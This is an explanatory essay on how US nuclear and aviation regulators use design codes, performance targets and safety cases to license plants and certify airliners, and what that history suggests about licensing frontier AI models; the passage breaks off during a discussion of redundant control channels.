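# Design rules in nuclear and aviation certification, and licensing frontier AI without them

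## Three ways to write a safety rule

In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's approval before it can operate a nuclear power plant or put a new type of airliner into passenger service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the airplanes. Each agency judges designs against written requirements it has built up over decades. No government has written comparable requirements for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Whether a regulator could license such a model anyway depends on how written design rules help the regulator and whether something else could serve the same purpose.

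Safety rules take several forms, which can differ widely even for a single hazard such as a jet engine fire. The engine burns fuel close to pipes that carry fuel, oil and hydraulic fluid. A leak can feed a fire that reaches a fuel tank or damages the flight controls.

One way to regulate engine fires is to name the required equipment. Part 25, the FAA's airworthiness standards for large airplanes, requires a fire extinguisher system for most of the "designated fire zones" around an engine. An engine's system must provide two discharges, each adequate by itself (*14 CFR 25.1195*, dating from 1964 and last amended in 1978).

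A separate FAA rule, for the makers of turbine engines, limits how often a fire may occur instead of requiring an extinguisher. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) lists "uncontrolled fire" among seven hazardous engine effects, and the manufacturer must show that such effects will occur no more than about once in ten million engine flight hours. The manufacturer decides how to design the engine to meet that limit. The 1984 version, which still appears in the FAA's *14 CFR part 33.75 Safety analysis* (2022), required only that no "probable" failure make the engine catch fire, and set no numerical limit.

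The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, adds a different kind of duty in *RA 1205*. The people responsible for an aircraft must argue, with evidence, that it is safe to operate and that they are operating it safely in a defined setting. An engine fire would be one of many hazards in that argument. The operator would have to explain why the measures against fire, whatever they are, are enough for this aircraft and its missions.

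The extinguisher requirement is a prescriptive rule, which fixes what a design must contain or how a company must build it. The fire frequency is a performance-based rule, which sets a result and leaves the design to the applicant. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) makes much the same distinction and adds that people must be able to measure or calculate the result. The British document is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Each form divides the work between regulator and applicant differently.

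| | Prescriptive rule | Performance-based rule | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the engineering thinking | The regulator, before any applicant arrives | The applicant, toward a target the regulator has set | The applicant or operator, who must also find the hazards |
| What the applicant must prove | The design has the feature | The design meets the target | The whole system is safe enough for its stated use |
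| What an inspector checks | The part, the drawing, the test record | The measured or calculated result and the assumptions under it | Whether the argument holds and the evidence supports it |

The applicant carries the burden of proof in every column, but the burden grows from left to right. With a prescriptive rule, the regulator has already carried part of it, because it had to justify the rule when writing it. Even for the modest 2007 engine rule, the FAA published a proposal, answered three comment letters and estimated ten-year costs of about $0.4 million against benefits of $0.7 million. With a safety case, nobody has settled in advance which hazards count. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a starting presumption that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

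### How each form fails

Prescriptive rules can become outdated. European regulators' accepted method for showing that an engine extinguisher is adequate is based on concentrations of halon, a gas that damages the ozone layer. EU law then banned halon in the engine extinguishers of any aircraft type whose maker applied for certification after 2014. *CS 25.1181 Designated fire zones* (2003), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's counterpart to Part 25, shows that the accepted method does not cover the substitutes. The ban did not affect the underlying requirement, because it names no chemical.

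They can also demand more than is needed for safety. EASA used to require fireproof engine cowlings (the covers around the engine) wherever a fire could reach them. Manufacturers showed that some portions needed less fire protection while the airplane was on the ground, where passengers can get out. Regulators accepted these designs as equally safe, and EASA eventually rewrote the rule to match, but only after a long run of similar applications.

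The more worrying failure is that a company may stop thinking about safety once it has the listed parts. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) weigh this box-ticking attitude against the advantages of specific rules, which give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce. Buhl and colleagues trace the spread of safety cases to the same complaint, made by critics after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, that design rules did not push companies to assess their systems as a whole.

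Performance-based rules are hard to verify when the result is too rare to observe. An engine running day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log ten million hours. The FAA concedes in the rule that "absolute proof is not possible" when probabilities are this low, and it accepts engineering judgment and previous experience instead. For some single parts, nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of failure. The FAA then requires the manufacturer to meet prescribed integrity requirements, so the performance-based rule relies partly on prescriptive ones.

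A calculated rate is also only as good as its assumptions. Safety analyses long assumed that mechanics would latch the engine's fan cowls properly and that someone would notice any unlatched cowl on the pre-flight walk-around. Airplanes kept losing cowls in flight, and the FAA's *Safety Assessment of Powerplant Installations* (2024) now treats those assumptions as invalid for some designs. According to the same document, engine specialists in the agency and in industry feared in the 1970s that applicants would use a low probability to excuse a hazard they could practically remove. The FAA responded in 1977 by requiring that no single failure, however unlikely, could endanger the airplane, with an exception for certain structural parts.

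The weakness of a safety case is that the party who wants the approval writes the argument. A reviewer needs enough expertise to see what the writer left out, which is harder than checking what is on the page. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases give false assurance for this reason. They also report little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners believe it does. Both sides can cite British experience after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft. In *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), the Military Aviation Authority complains that people had applied the term "safety case" "liberally, inconsistently and with a variety of prefixes". According to the Authority, safety cases often pile up evidence without explaining how it bears on the claim.

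### The layers of a regime

Real regimes combine these forms in layers, as the rules for the wall between an engine and the rest of the airplane show. At the top, a US statute directs the FAA to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards, and it leaves the rules for firewalls to the agency. The next layer is regulation. The European regulation, which is similar to the American one, requires the manufacturer to isolate each engine behind fireproof firewalls. An industry standard, ISO 2685, sets the test conditions for "fireproof". Official guidance adds that a firewall made of stainless steel sheet 0.4 millimeters thick may not need the fire test.

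The last layer is the means of compliance, which is the test, analysis or standard an applicant uses to show that it has met a rule. EASA's default for engine fire protection is a full-scale fire test. An applicant may instead offer component tests, tests of similar installations, service experience with similar airplanes, or analysis.

Only the statute and the regulations are legally binding. EASA describes its guidance as "a means, but not the only means" of compliance, and the FAA will also consider other methods. But an applicant who departs from the guidance has to persuade the regulator that the alternative complies, so most of the practical detail of a regime is in documents that have no legal force.

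Because of this layering, "prescriptive", the usual word for the nuclear and aviation codes, only partly describes their upper layers. European regulation, for example, sets a goal by forbidding a "hazardous quantity" of flammable fluid from draining into a fire zone after the crew has shut off the flow. Applicants and officials interpreted "hazardous quantity" inconsistently, so EASA issued guidance under which 0.95 liters or less is not hazardous. Even the extinguisher rule sets a goal, a system "adequate to extinguish fires", before specifying two discharges.

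The nuclear rules follow the same pattern. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.48 Fire protection* requires each plant to have a fire protection plan that satisfies Criterion 3 of the General Design Criteria (GDC), the minimum design requirements for US water-cooled plants. Criterion 3 is a broad instruction to design and locate important equipment to minimize fire risk. For plants operating before 1979, *Appendix R to Part 50* specifies the required features. For small airplanes, the FAA regulates engine fires by outcome. *§ 23.2440* requires each fire zone to have a means to "isolate and mitigate hazards", but does not require two discharges.

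Large airplanes must meet several kinds of safety rule at once. They are subject to specific fire rules and to a general rule that prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe and limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. An engine that barely meets its maker's target for uncontrolled fire may therefore fail the airplane rules once it is installed. Safety case regimes also mix kinds of rule. For example, British military aircraft need a safety case, and they also need flight recorders to obtain a type certificate.

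In 2018 the National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* dropped the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" because people use them inconsistently. It instead sorts rules by whether they fix means or ends, and by whether they address one contributor to a risk or the risk as a whole. People often call a requirement to run a safety management system performance-based, but under this scheme it fixes means, because it tells the company to manage safety without specifying an outcome. I think any duty to write a safety case belongs close to this category, since the regulator can directly enforce only that the company produces an argument.

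### What a design code gives a licensing decision

Licensing and certification both end in a yes or a no. A nuclear license permits a company to build or operate a particular plant. A type certificate approves an aircraft design, not an individual aircraft. Officials don't start either decision by simply asking whether the plant or design is safe. An applicant for a type certificate must show that the design meets all the applicable requirements, which is a narrower question and far easier to answer. The regulator had to decide the harder question of how much safety is enough when it wrote those requirements.

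A design code is the full set of written design rules, guidance and engineering standards that a regulator uses to judge a design. It gives the regulator a finite list of questions to settle. For example, European regulation lists by number the sections that apply to a designated fire zone in an engine installation, including those on drainage, shut-off valves, firewalls, extinguishers and detectors. The applicant can budget for meeting them, and the reviewer knows when the review is over. The list is the same for everyone, so a second manufacturer with a similar engine faces the same questions as the first. The FAA's 2007 rule made American and European requirements for engine analysis nearly the same, so a manufacturer now faces similar questions on that subject from both regulators.

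A code also lets an official refuse a design by pointing to the section it does not meet, rather than having to prove that the airplane would have crashed. Without a code, a refusal depends on one expert's judgment against another's, and the applicant usually has more experts.

The code also includes lessons from earlier accidents, so designers have to guard against failures they may not know about. In May 2013 an Airbus A319 at London Heathrow lost its fan cowls, which damaged a fuel line and led to an engine fire. EASA learned from reports of such losses that hanging latch handles and visible gaps had not reliably stopped crews from taking off with open cowls. In 2018 it issued requirements that a cowl stay shut even if one latch fails, and that crews have a reliable way to check that it is shut before each takeoff.

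All of this works best for machines that resemble earlier ones. The FAA does not require a calculation of the chance that several engines will shut down independently, because modern turbine engines have a long and good record. It limits that concession to typical modern turbine engines, and any other engine, including a new kind, must be shown to be equally reliable to qualify.

### Frontier models

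A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Buhl and colleagues use one trillion parameters in their illustrative example. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over a huge collection of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that it predicts the text better. The developer then fine-tunes the model. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and further training adjusts the parameters so that it produces more of the kind they prefer.

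No engineer writes out what a model will do in each situation. Developers can describe the behavior they want and train toward it, but they have to test the model to learn how it behaves. An aircraft designer can explain how two discharges produce a concentration of gas that puts out a fire, and can check that concentration in a flight test. A rule for AI could also require a specific feature. Schuett and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to fine-tune their models with human feedback. An inspector could confirm that a company had done so and still know little about whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

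A performance-based rule would need a result that someone can measure or calculate, and the NRC warns in its white paper that such a criterion may not be feasible for some activities. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers meet them, and move toward specific rules as knowledge improves. They explicitly assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules themselves, and they acknowledge that the case for more rules at the outset is stronger if this assumption is wrong. Even if it is right, regulators still need grounds for allowing one model to go ahead and not another.

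## The General Design Criteria for US nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated American reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, approved nuclear power plants for more than a decade without a design code. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. A company applying to build a plant described the design, analyzed how it might fail and argued that the public would be safe. AEC staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then judged each plant individually. The company's submission resembled what regulators now call a safety case.

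The AEC often approved construction before a plant's design was complete. If an applicant had not yet supplied all the technical information, the AEC issued a "provisional" construction permit. According to the history in the NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the AEC almost never converted a provisional permit into a final one, and in 1970 it dropped the word "provisional" but kept the same test for issuing a permit. Missing information also slowed reviews. In 1968 the AEC set minimum contents for an applicant's preliminary safety report, hoping to reduce the "time-consuming exchanges" in which its staff asked for more information.

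### Writing the code

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote design criteria mainly to make licensing faster and clearer. A seven-member panel had studied how to streamline the process, and one of its main recommendations was a set of criteria for the construction permit stage, according to the AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967). The staff had already started on them, and in November 1965 the agency issued 27 draft criteria in a press release. They were largely principles the staff had been using to judge applications, and the AEC said the 1967 version added no new requirements.

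Twenty-two individuals and organizations commented on the 1965 draft, including Westinghouse, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the governor of New Jersey and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program. Nobody objected to having criteria, but they disagreed about how detailed they should be. Some wanted only objectives, with no instructions on how to meet them, while others wanted more comprehensive and specific rules. One commenter considered the draft criteria to be principles rather than criteria.

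The AEC published a longer draft of 70 criteria in July 1967, and manufacturers and utilities negotiated over the wording. A staff paper in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* lists the main changes. The draft had required two independent emergency cooling systems. Commenters called the second one unnecessary, and the staff agreed to accept one system with enough built-in backup equipment. The draft had also set specific temperature margins to keep the reactor's pressure boundary from cracking. Reactor manufacturers wanted the whole criterion deleted but accepted it after the staff removed the numbers.

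The staff rejected some of the commenters' requests. Commenters wanted to cite an industry standard without showing that it was good enough, but the staff still required applicants to evaluate each standard because many nuclear standards were in trial use and nobody could assume they were sufficient. The staff also refused to drop the requirement for a power supply from outside the plant.

The criteria became less detailed but gained legal force. The 1967 draft offered "guidance" for all types of power reactor. The final version set "minimum requirements", but only for water-cooled plants similar in design and location to plants that already had construction permits, where the AEC had licensing experience. For any other type, it remained guidance.

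The AEC adopted the criteria in February 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations, and they took effect that May. By then the AEC had issued construction permits for dozens of plants, including Oconee in South Carolina and Surry in Virginia, which still operate. The NRC later compared some of the oldest plants with its newer criteria and required changes where it thought the differences mattered. In 1992 it decided not to apply the General Design Criteria to any plant whose construction permit was issued before May 21, 1971. It reasoned that the AEC had reviewed each of these plants individually and found it safe, and that other regulatory processes would keep them safe. The older plants must still meet many specific rules written since, including the fire protection requirements of Appendix R and the limits on emergency cooling discussed below.

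### What Appendix A contains

There are 55 criteria in six groups. The numbers run to 64 because 6 to 9, 47 to 49, 58 and 59 are unused.

| Group | Criteria | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Overall requirements | 1–5 | Quality control, natural hazards, fire, accident conditions, equipment shared between reactors |
| Protection by multiple fission product barriers | 10–19 | Reactor core, coolant piping, containment building, electrical power, control room |
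| Protection and reactivity control systems | 20–29 | Automatic shutdown and control of the chain reaction |
| Fluid systems | 30–46 | Cooling in normal operation and in accidents |
| Reactor containment | 50–57 | Strength, leak testing and isolation valves |
| Fuel and radioactivity control | 60–64 | Fuel storage, radioactive releases and monitoring |

J.N. Sorensen's NRC paper *Some Observations on Risk-Informing Appendices A & B* (2002), written for the reactor safeguards committee, attributes the gaps in the criteria's numbering to drafters who later merged or deleted criteria while trying to keep the earlier numbers. Thirteen of the 55 criteria only cover inspecting or testing equipment that other criteria require.

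Each applicant writes principal design criteria for its own plant. For a water-cooled plant, the General Design Criteria set the minimum. Once the agency accepts the applicant's criteria, they become part of the construction permit. Before it grants an operating license, the agency checks that the finished plant satisfies them and that the applicant has justified any changes.

Appendix A also defines four terms, and two of the definitions determine which accidents and upsets a designer must plan for. A "loss of coolant accident" includes every pipe break up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the coolant system, with water escaping from both ends. "Anticipated operational occurrences" are upsets that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing all power from the grid. Without these definitions, each applicant could argue that its design need only handle a smaller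 pipe break, or that a loss of grid power is too rare to plan for.

Most of the criteria describe a function or a property. Criterion 11 requires the physics of the core to counteract a rapid rise in the chain reaction. In a water-cooled reactor, hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the reaction before any equipment acts. Criterion 2 covers earthquakes, floods and storms. The designer must consider the most severe events in the historical record for the area, then add a margin to allow for the record's limited length and accuracy. The criterion does not specify the size of the margin.

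Criterion 17, on electrical power, comes closer to specifying hardware. It requires a plant to have one power supply on site and another from the grid, with the grid power arriving over two physically independent transmission lines. The lines may share a strip of land, but the design must minimize the chance that they fail together.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the notice that adopted Appendix A, describes the criteria as unfinished. It lists several matters for which the agency had not yet developed requirements, including how much backup a cooling system needs and how to guard against faults that disable duplicate equipment at the same time. Applicants still had to address these matters in their designs. More than thirty years later, Sorensen's NRC paper described the same list as part of Appendix A.

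### The single-failure criterion

Nine of the criteria require a system to do its job "assuming a single failure". A single failure is any occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one occurrence disables several components, that counts as a single failure.

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can deliver enough water. A reviewer assumes one pump does not start and checks that the other can cool the core. The reviewer then does the same for each valve and generator in turn. If both pumps draw power from one switchboard, a fault there stops them both, so the design fails and the company must give one pump a separate supply.

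This test does not require an estimate of how often pumps fail. That was useful in 1971, because the first full study of accident probabilities at American plants did not appear until 1975. An applicant and a reviewer could agree on whether the drawing showed a second pump even if they disagreed about how likely a failure was.

The test also does not account for how reliable the pumps are. Two pumps that each fail once in a hundred attempts will pass, and so will two that each fail once in ten. If the failures are independent, the worse pair will leave the core without water a hundred times as often. The AEC also left open how to treat pipes and other passive parts in fluid systems, and how to address the possibility that two identical pumps share a manufacturing defect. The test does not cover everything people do, either. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators,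 misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water that would have kept the core covered.

### From Criterion 35 to 2,200 degrees

Emergency cooling shows how a broad principle in Appendix A leads to a number that an official can check. Criterion 35 requires a system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling" after a loss of coolant. The system must prevent fuel damage that would interfere with further cooling, keep the reaction between the metal and the water negligible, and work despite a single failure.

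The AEC needed only basic reactor physics to require "abundant" emergency core cooling. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power. If a large pipe breaks, the water boils away or escapes, and the fuel heats up within seconds. But a designer can't calculate how much water a pump must deliver from the word "abundant".

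The next rule down, 10 CFR 50.46, supplies the numbers. They concern the cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the uranium fuel pellets. In a calculated accident:

- the cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius);
- oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the reaction with steam may not produce more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

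The rule also requires that the core stay in a shape that water can cool, and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

Choosing these limits required laboratory work on how cladding fails. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. The metal also takes up oxygen and becomes brittle, so a tube that survives the heat may shatter when cold water reaches it. Researchers at Oak Ridge heated pieces of cladding in steam, cooled them and crushed them to see whether they bent or broke. Pieces heated to higher temperatures could be brittle even with modest oxidation, so the rule limits both temperature and oxidation.

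According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, the AEC worried that cladding could swell until it blocked the flow of water, or break up and let the pellets fall into a heap that water could not cool. The commissioners thought the temperature and oxidation limits alone would keep the core coolable, but they retained the separate requirement for a coolable core because they regarded it as the basic objective.

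A company has to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a reactor's largest pipe broke, because it can't test this on a working reactor. It uses a computer model of the heat, steam and water, which the NRC has to accept. Appendix K to Part 50 lists assumptions that a traditional model must use, many of them deliberately pessimistic. One is that radioactive decay after shutdown produces 20 percent more heat than the value in the 1971 industry standard. Since 1988 companies have been allowed to use a more realistic model instead, if they account for the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. NRC guidance describes acceptable ways to build such a model.

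The dispute over the cooling rules centered on these models. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break instead of reaching the simulated core. The AEC issued interim limits in June 1971, including a maximum cladding temperature of 2,300 degrees. Opponents of several plants challenged the limits, and in January 1972 the agency opened a national hearing that ran into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

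The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, argued that nobody had tested the models well enough to rely on them. Under questioning, some government researchers expressed similar doubts. Manufacturers replied that the Idaho apparatus was too small and too unlike a real reactor to show that emergency cooling would fail, and that the interim limits were already cautious. In December 1973 the commissioners lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, added the oxidation limit and wrote the pessimistic assumptions into the regulation. They kept licensing plants while they waited for larger tests. The first such test with a nuclear core took place in Idaho in 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted.

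On this evidence the limits erred on the safe side, but only for the fuel plants used at the time. Utilities have since left fuel in the reactor longer to get more energy from each ton of uranium. Experiments in the early 1980s showed that heavily used pellets can break into small pieces and settle into swollen sections of the cladding. The NRC gave the problem low priority because it judged that the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K more than made up for the extra heat. It dropped the problem as a separate issue in 1995. In 2006 the Halden reactor in Norway tested a fuel segment used well beyond the limit in most American safety analyses, and a large amount of fuel escaped through the burst cladding. More than 40 percent of the fuel in that segment had turned nearly to powder.

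By 2008 NRC researchers were recommending new limits, because the old ones might not be strict enough for heavily used fuel. The staff drafted a replacement rule, 50.46c, and concluded in 2015 that operating reactors faced "no imminent safety concern" from escaping fuel. The commissioners sent the draft back in April 2024 without adopting it. The exact limits had given inspectors and designers a definite standard for fifty years, but the agency had spent sixteen of those years trying to change them.

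### How prescriptive the criteria are

Sorensen's NRC paper describes the criteria as qualitative and as reflecting the state of reactor design in the mid-1960s. Both descriptions seem right. Appendix A rarely gives a number. An exception is Criterion 19, which limits the radiation dose to people in the control room during an accident to 5 rem, the same as the current annual limit for nuclear workers. The applicant usually chooses the pumps, pipe sizes and concrete thickness.

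The criteria largely determine what kind of plant to build, one with a nearly leaktight containment, backup equipment for each important safety function, and power from both the grid and on-site sources. In the National Academy of Sciences' terms, they specify means more often than ends, but at the level of whole systems. An engineer still could not build a plant from Appendix A alone.

As with the fire rules, the detailed prescriptions are mostly in lower layers, in this case 50.46 and Appendix K. These took longer to write because they required experiments as well as experience. The AEC adopted Criterion 35 almost three years before it settled on the 2,200-degree limit, and it kept issuing licenses in the meantime.

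### The 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (Executive Order 14300). The agency published its main proposal on reactor licensing in July 2026. The proposal is 553 pages long (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and contains 17 separate measures, by POWER Magazine's count. The NRC estimates that these measures would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total, before discounting.

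The broadest proposed change to Appendix A concerns plants that depart from a criterion. Applicants currently must request a formal exemption, which the NRC can grant only if it finds special circumstances. Under the proposal, they would instead justify the departure in the license application. The NRC describes this as a clarification that would not change how it reviews the justification. The 1971 text partly supports that reading, since it already required applicants to identify and justify departures and did not mention exemptions.

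The proposal would also rewrite two criteria. Criterion 28 limits how quickly a fault can speed up the chain reaction. Applicants must now analyze accidents in which a control rod shoots or drops out of the core, but under the proposal they could propose a different accident that suits their design. Criterion 19's radiation dose limit for the control room would rise from 5 to 10 rem, and an applicant could argue for up to 25.

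The NRC justifies the higher dose by arguing that a very strict limit can itself expose workers to radiation. To show that the control room would meet the limit after a severe accident, a plant may have to do extra maintenance in radioactive areas. The agency estimates that a lifetime dose of 10 rem raises a worker's chance of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.4 percent, and that immediate illness begins at far higher doses. By these estimates, the added risk to operators in a rare accident would be small, but the benefit depends on how much maintenance plants would avoid.

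For emergency cooling, the NRC would add 50.46a as an alternative to 50.46, and companies could choose to keep using the existing limits. The new section would draw on the performance-based approach and the research on brittle cladding from the abandoned 50.46c. It is part of a set of changes that would let plants use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in the reactor longer, which has made the problem of escaping fuel harder to postpone.

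Two other new sections, 50.220 and 52.220, could matter more than any of these changes. They would let a company propose its own acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive ones, as long as the plant kept adequate safety margins and defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one. The NRC considered revising the prescriptive rules one by one, but decided this would take too many resources and might disturb the licenses of operating plants. It would record the alternatives it approves so that later applicants could use them. The AEC built its first criteria in much the same way, from decisions it had already made.

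Supporters of the overhaul argue that rules written around older technology slow down safe designs. The NRC said in a press release that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that it would speed up new reactors and expand the capacity of existing ones, according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The history of 50.46 gives this argument some support, because the rule named particular cladding alloys and plants needed exemptions to use newer ones, even after the NRC had accepted them elsewhere.

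The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which also reviewed the original criteria, supports the proposal overall. But its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) warns that so many rule changes made so quickly could contradict one another, and that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. The committee also questions a provision that would let plant owners use risk calculations to approve more of their own changes. Owners would have to judge whether enough safety margin remained, and the draft guidance contains little about how to do so. The committee wants the NRC to audit the early cases.

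Its most telling objection is to a statement in the draft guidance that any plant complying with Part 50 automatically has adequate defense in depth. The committee accepts this for large water-cooled plants, because the AEC and the NRC wrote Part 50 around them. It sees no reason to assume the same of a reactor with a different coolant and little operating history, and suggests assessing such designs separately. Other reactor types can also use Part 53, a licensing route that the NRC completed in March 2026.

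The July proposal had a 45-day comment period. In September the NRC proposed a second overhaul, on topics such as earthquake design and control room staffing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) does not include Appendix A or 50.46 in its list of changes. By then the agency had nearly finished proposing the rules that the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. On October 28 the trade site ISSSource reported the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had made final under the order, a rule that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). The changes to Appendix A and the new cooling rule were therefore still proposals at the end of October.

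## Part 25, the US airworthiness rules for large airplanes

Part 25 is far longer than the General Design Criteria. It has hundreds of sections, on subjects from wing strength to seat belts, and the FAA had amended it about 150 times by 2024. An amendment normally covers only applications filed after it takes effect, so airplanes in production at the same time may have to meet different versions of Part 25. The applicant and the FAA have to settle which version governs a design before anyone can judge it.

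### How a company wins a type certificate

A design's certification basis is the set of requirements it must meet. For a new large airplane, this is normally the Part 25 rules in force when the company applies, which stay fixed for five years. The FAA can add special conditions for novel features that the rules do not cover. It can also grant exemptions, or accept a design that departs from a rule but is equally safe. A new version of an existing airplane may keep some older requirements, which saves the manufacturer from redesigning parts it did not plan to change.

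The company then writes certification plans, which match each requirement to a means of compliance. The FAA advises applicants to get its agreement to these plans early, because a company that spends two years on the wrong test may have to start again.

Tests and analyses take up most of the following years. Engineers break parts in laboratories, run computer models and fly prototypes. Inspectors check that the test article matches the drawings, since testing a different part would prove nothing about the design. FAA pilots also fly the airplane.

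Finally, someone must find that the design complies with each requirement. Congress allows the FAA to delegate this work, and the manufacturer's employees make many of the findings for it. They often know the design better than any official could, and delegation lets the FAA concentrate on what is new or risky. But the manufacturer pays their salaries and wants the certificate. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Since 2020 the law has required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work.

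### A fixed margin and a timed test

Part 25 requires an airplane's structure to carry its limit load, the greatest load engineers expect it to meet in service, without harmful permanent bending. The structure must also carry 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking. For example, the limit load on a large airliner's wings in a pull-up is usually 2.5 times the airplane's weight, so the wings must carry 3.75 times its weight without breaking.

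The factor of 1.5 allows for weak batches of metal, calculation errors and unexpectedly violent gusts without anyone having to estimate their probabilities. It also makes a shortfall obvious. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a test at about 1.45 times the limit load, and Airbus had to reinforce it.

The evacuation rule instead specifies a result. For an airplane with more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must show that everyone aboard can reach the ground within 90 seconds when the airplane is full. The standard demonstration takes place in darkness, with half the exits blocked and bags and blankets strewn in the aisles. At least 35 percent of the passengers must be over 50, and passengers must not know in advance which exits will open. In the A380's demonstration, 873 people got out in 78 seconds.

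Volunteers in a hangar do not face smoke or panic, so the result is more useful for comparing cabins than for predicting how long a real escape would take. The test can also injure people, and a 1991 demonstration of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 left a volunteer paralyzed. The FAA now often accepts a combination of analysis and smaller tests instead.

### Section 25.1309

Neither approach suits the electronics, hydraulics and software that fly a modern airliner, which can fail in thousands of combinations. Section 25.1309 covers most of these systems by requiring that a failure be rarer the more harm it would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the section, gives these categories and approximate upper limits:

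| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

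An applicant first lists what each system does and what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. Engineers and pilots rate the severity of each outcome. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis the applicant must do. For the worst outcomes, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then combine the failure rates of the parts to estimate how likely the accident is.

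Section 25.1309, which the FAA describes as performance-based, also contains the ban on catastrophic single failures. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice of the section's latest revision, the FAA chose the term "fault tolerance" over "redundancy" so that nobody would read the section as prescribing a design. In practice, however, the ban usually leads designers to some form of backup.

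The section has exceptions, including escape slides and emergency lighting. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating a probability. It therefore requires specific features or reliability tests for this equipment.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the British certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures of airplane systems caused 10 percent of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours, and decided that all the systems on a new airplane combined should cause fewer than that.

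Adding up the probability of every possible catastrophe proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could cause a disaster, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1 million × 10 percent ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. All three inputs were rough, and the last was chosen largely for convenience. If an airplane had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which is the rate the British had started with for accidents from all causes. Even with 100 conditions at the limit, a fleet flying 3 million hours a year would have a severe accident about every three years. Real airplanes do much better, partly because many of their failure conditions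 are well below the limit.

The FAA does not treat one in a billion as a target for accident rates, and it will not accept a calculated probability that low if experience shows that the failure happens. It has kept the figure because airplanes certified this way have had acceptable safety records. Those records support the whole method, including the ban on single failures and the engineering judgment, more than the figure.

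### Two channels and a shared fault

Backup equipment makes such small probabilities look achievable. Suppose an airplane would crash if it lost a certain control function, and two identical channels can each perform it. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both during a one-hour flight is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

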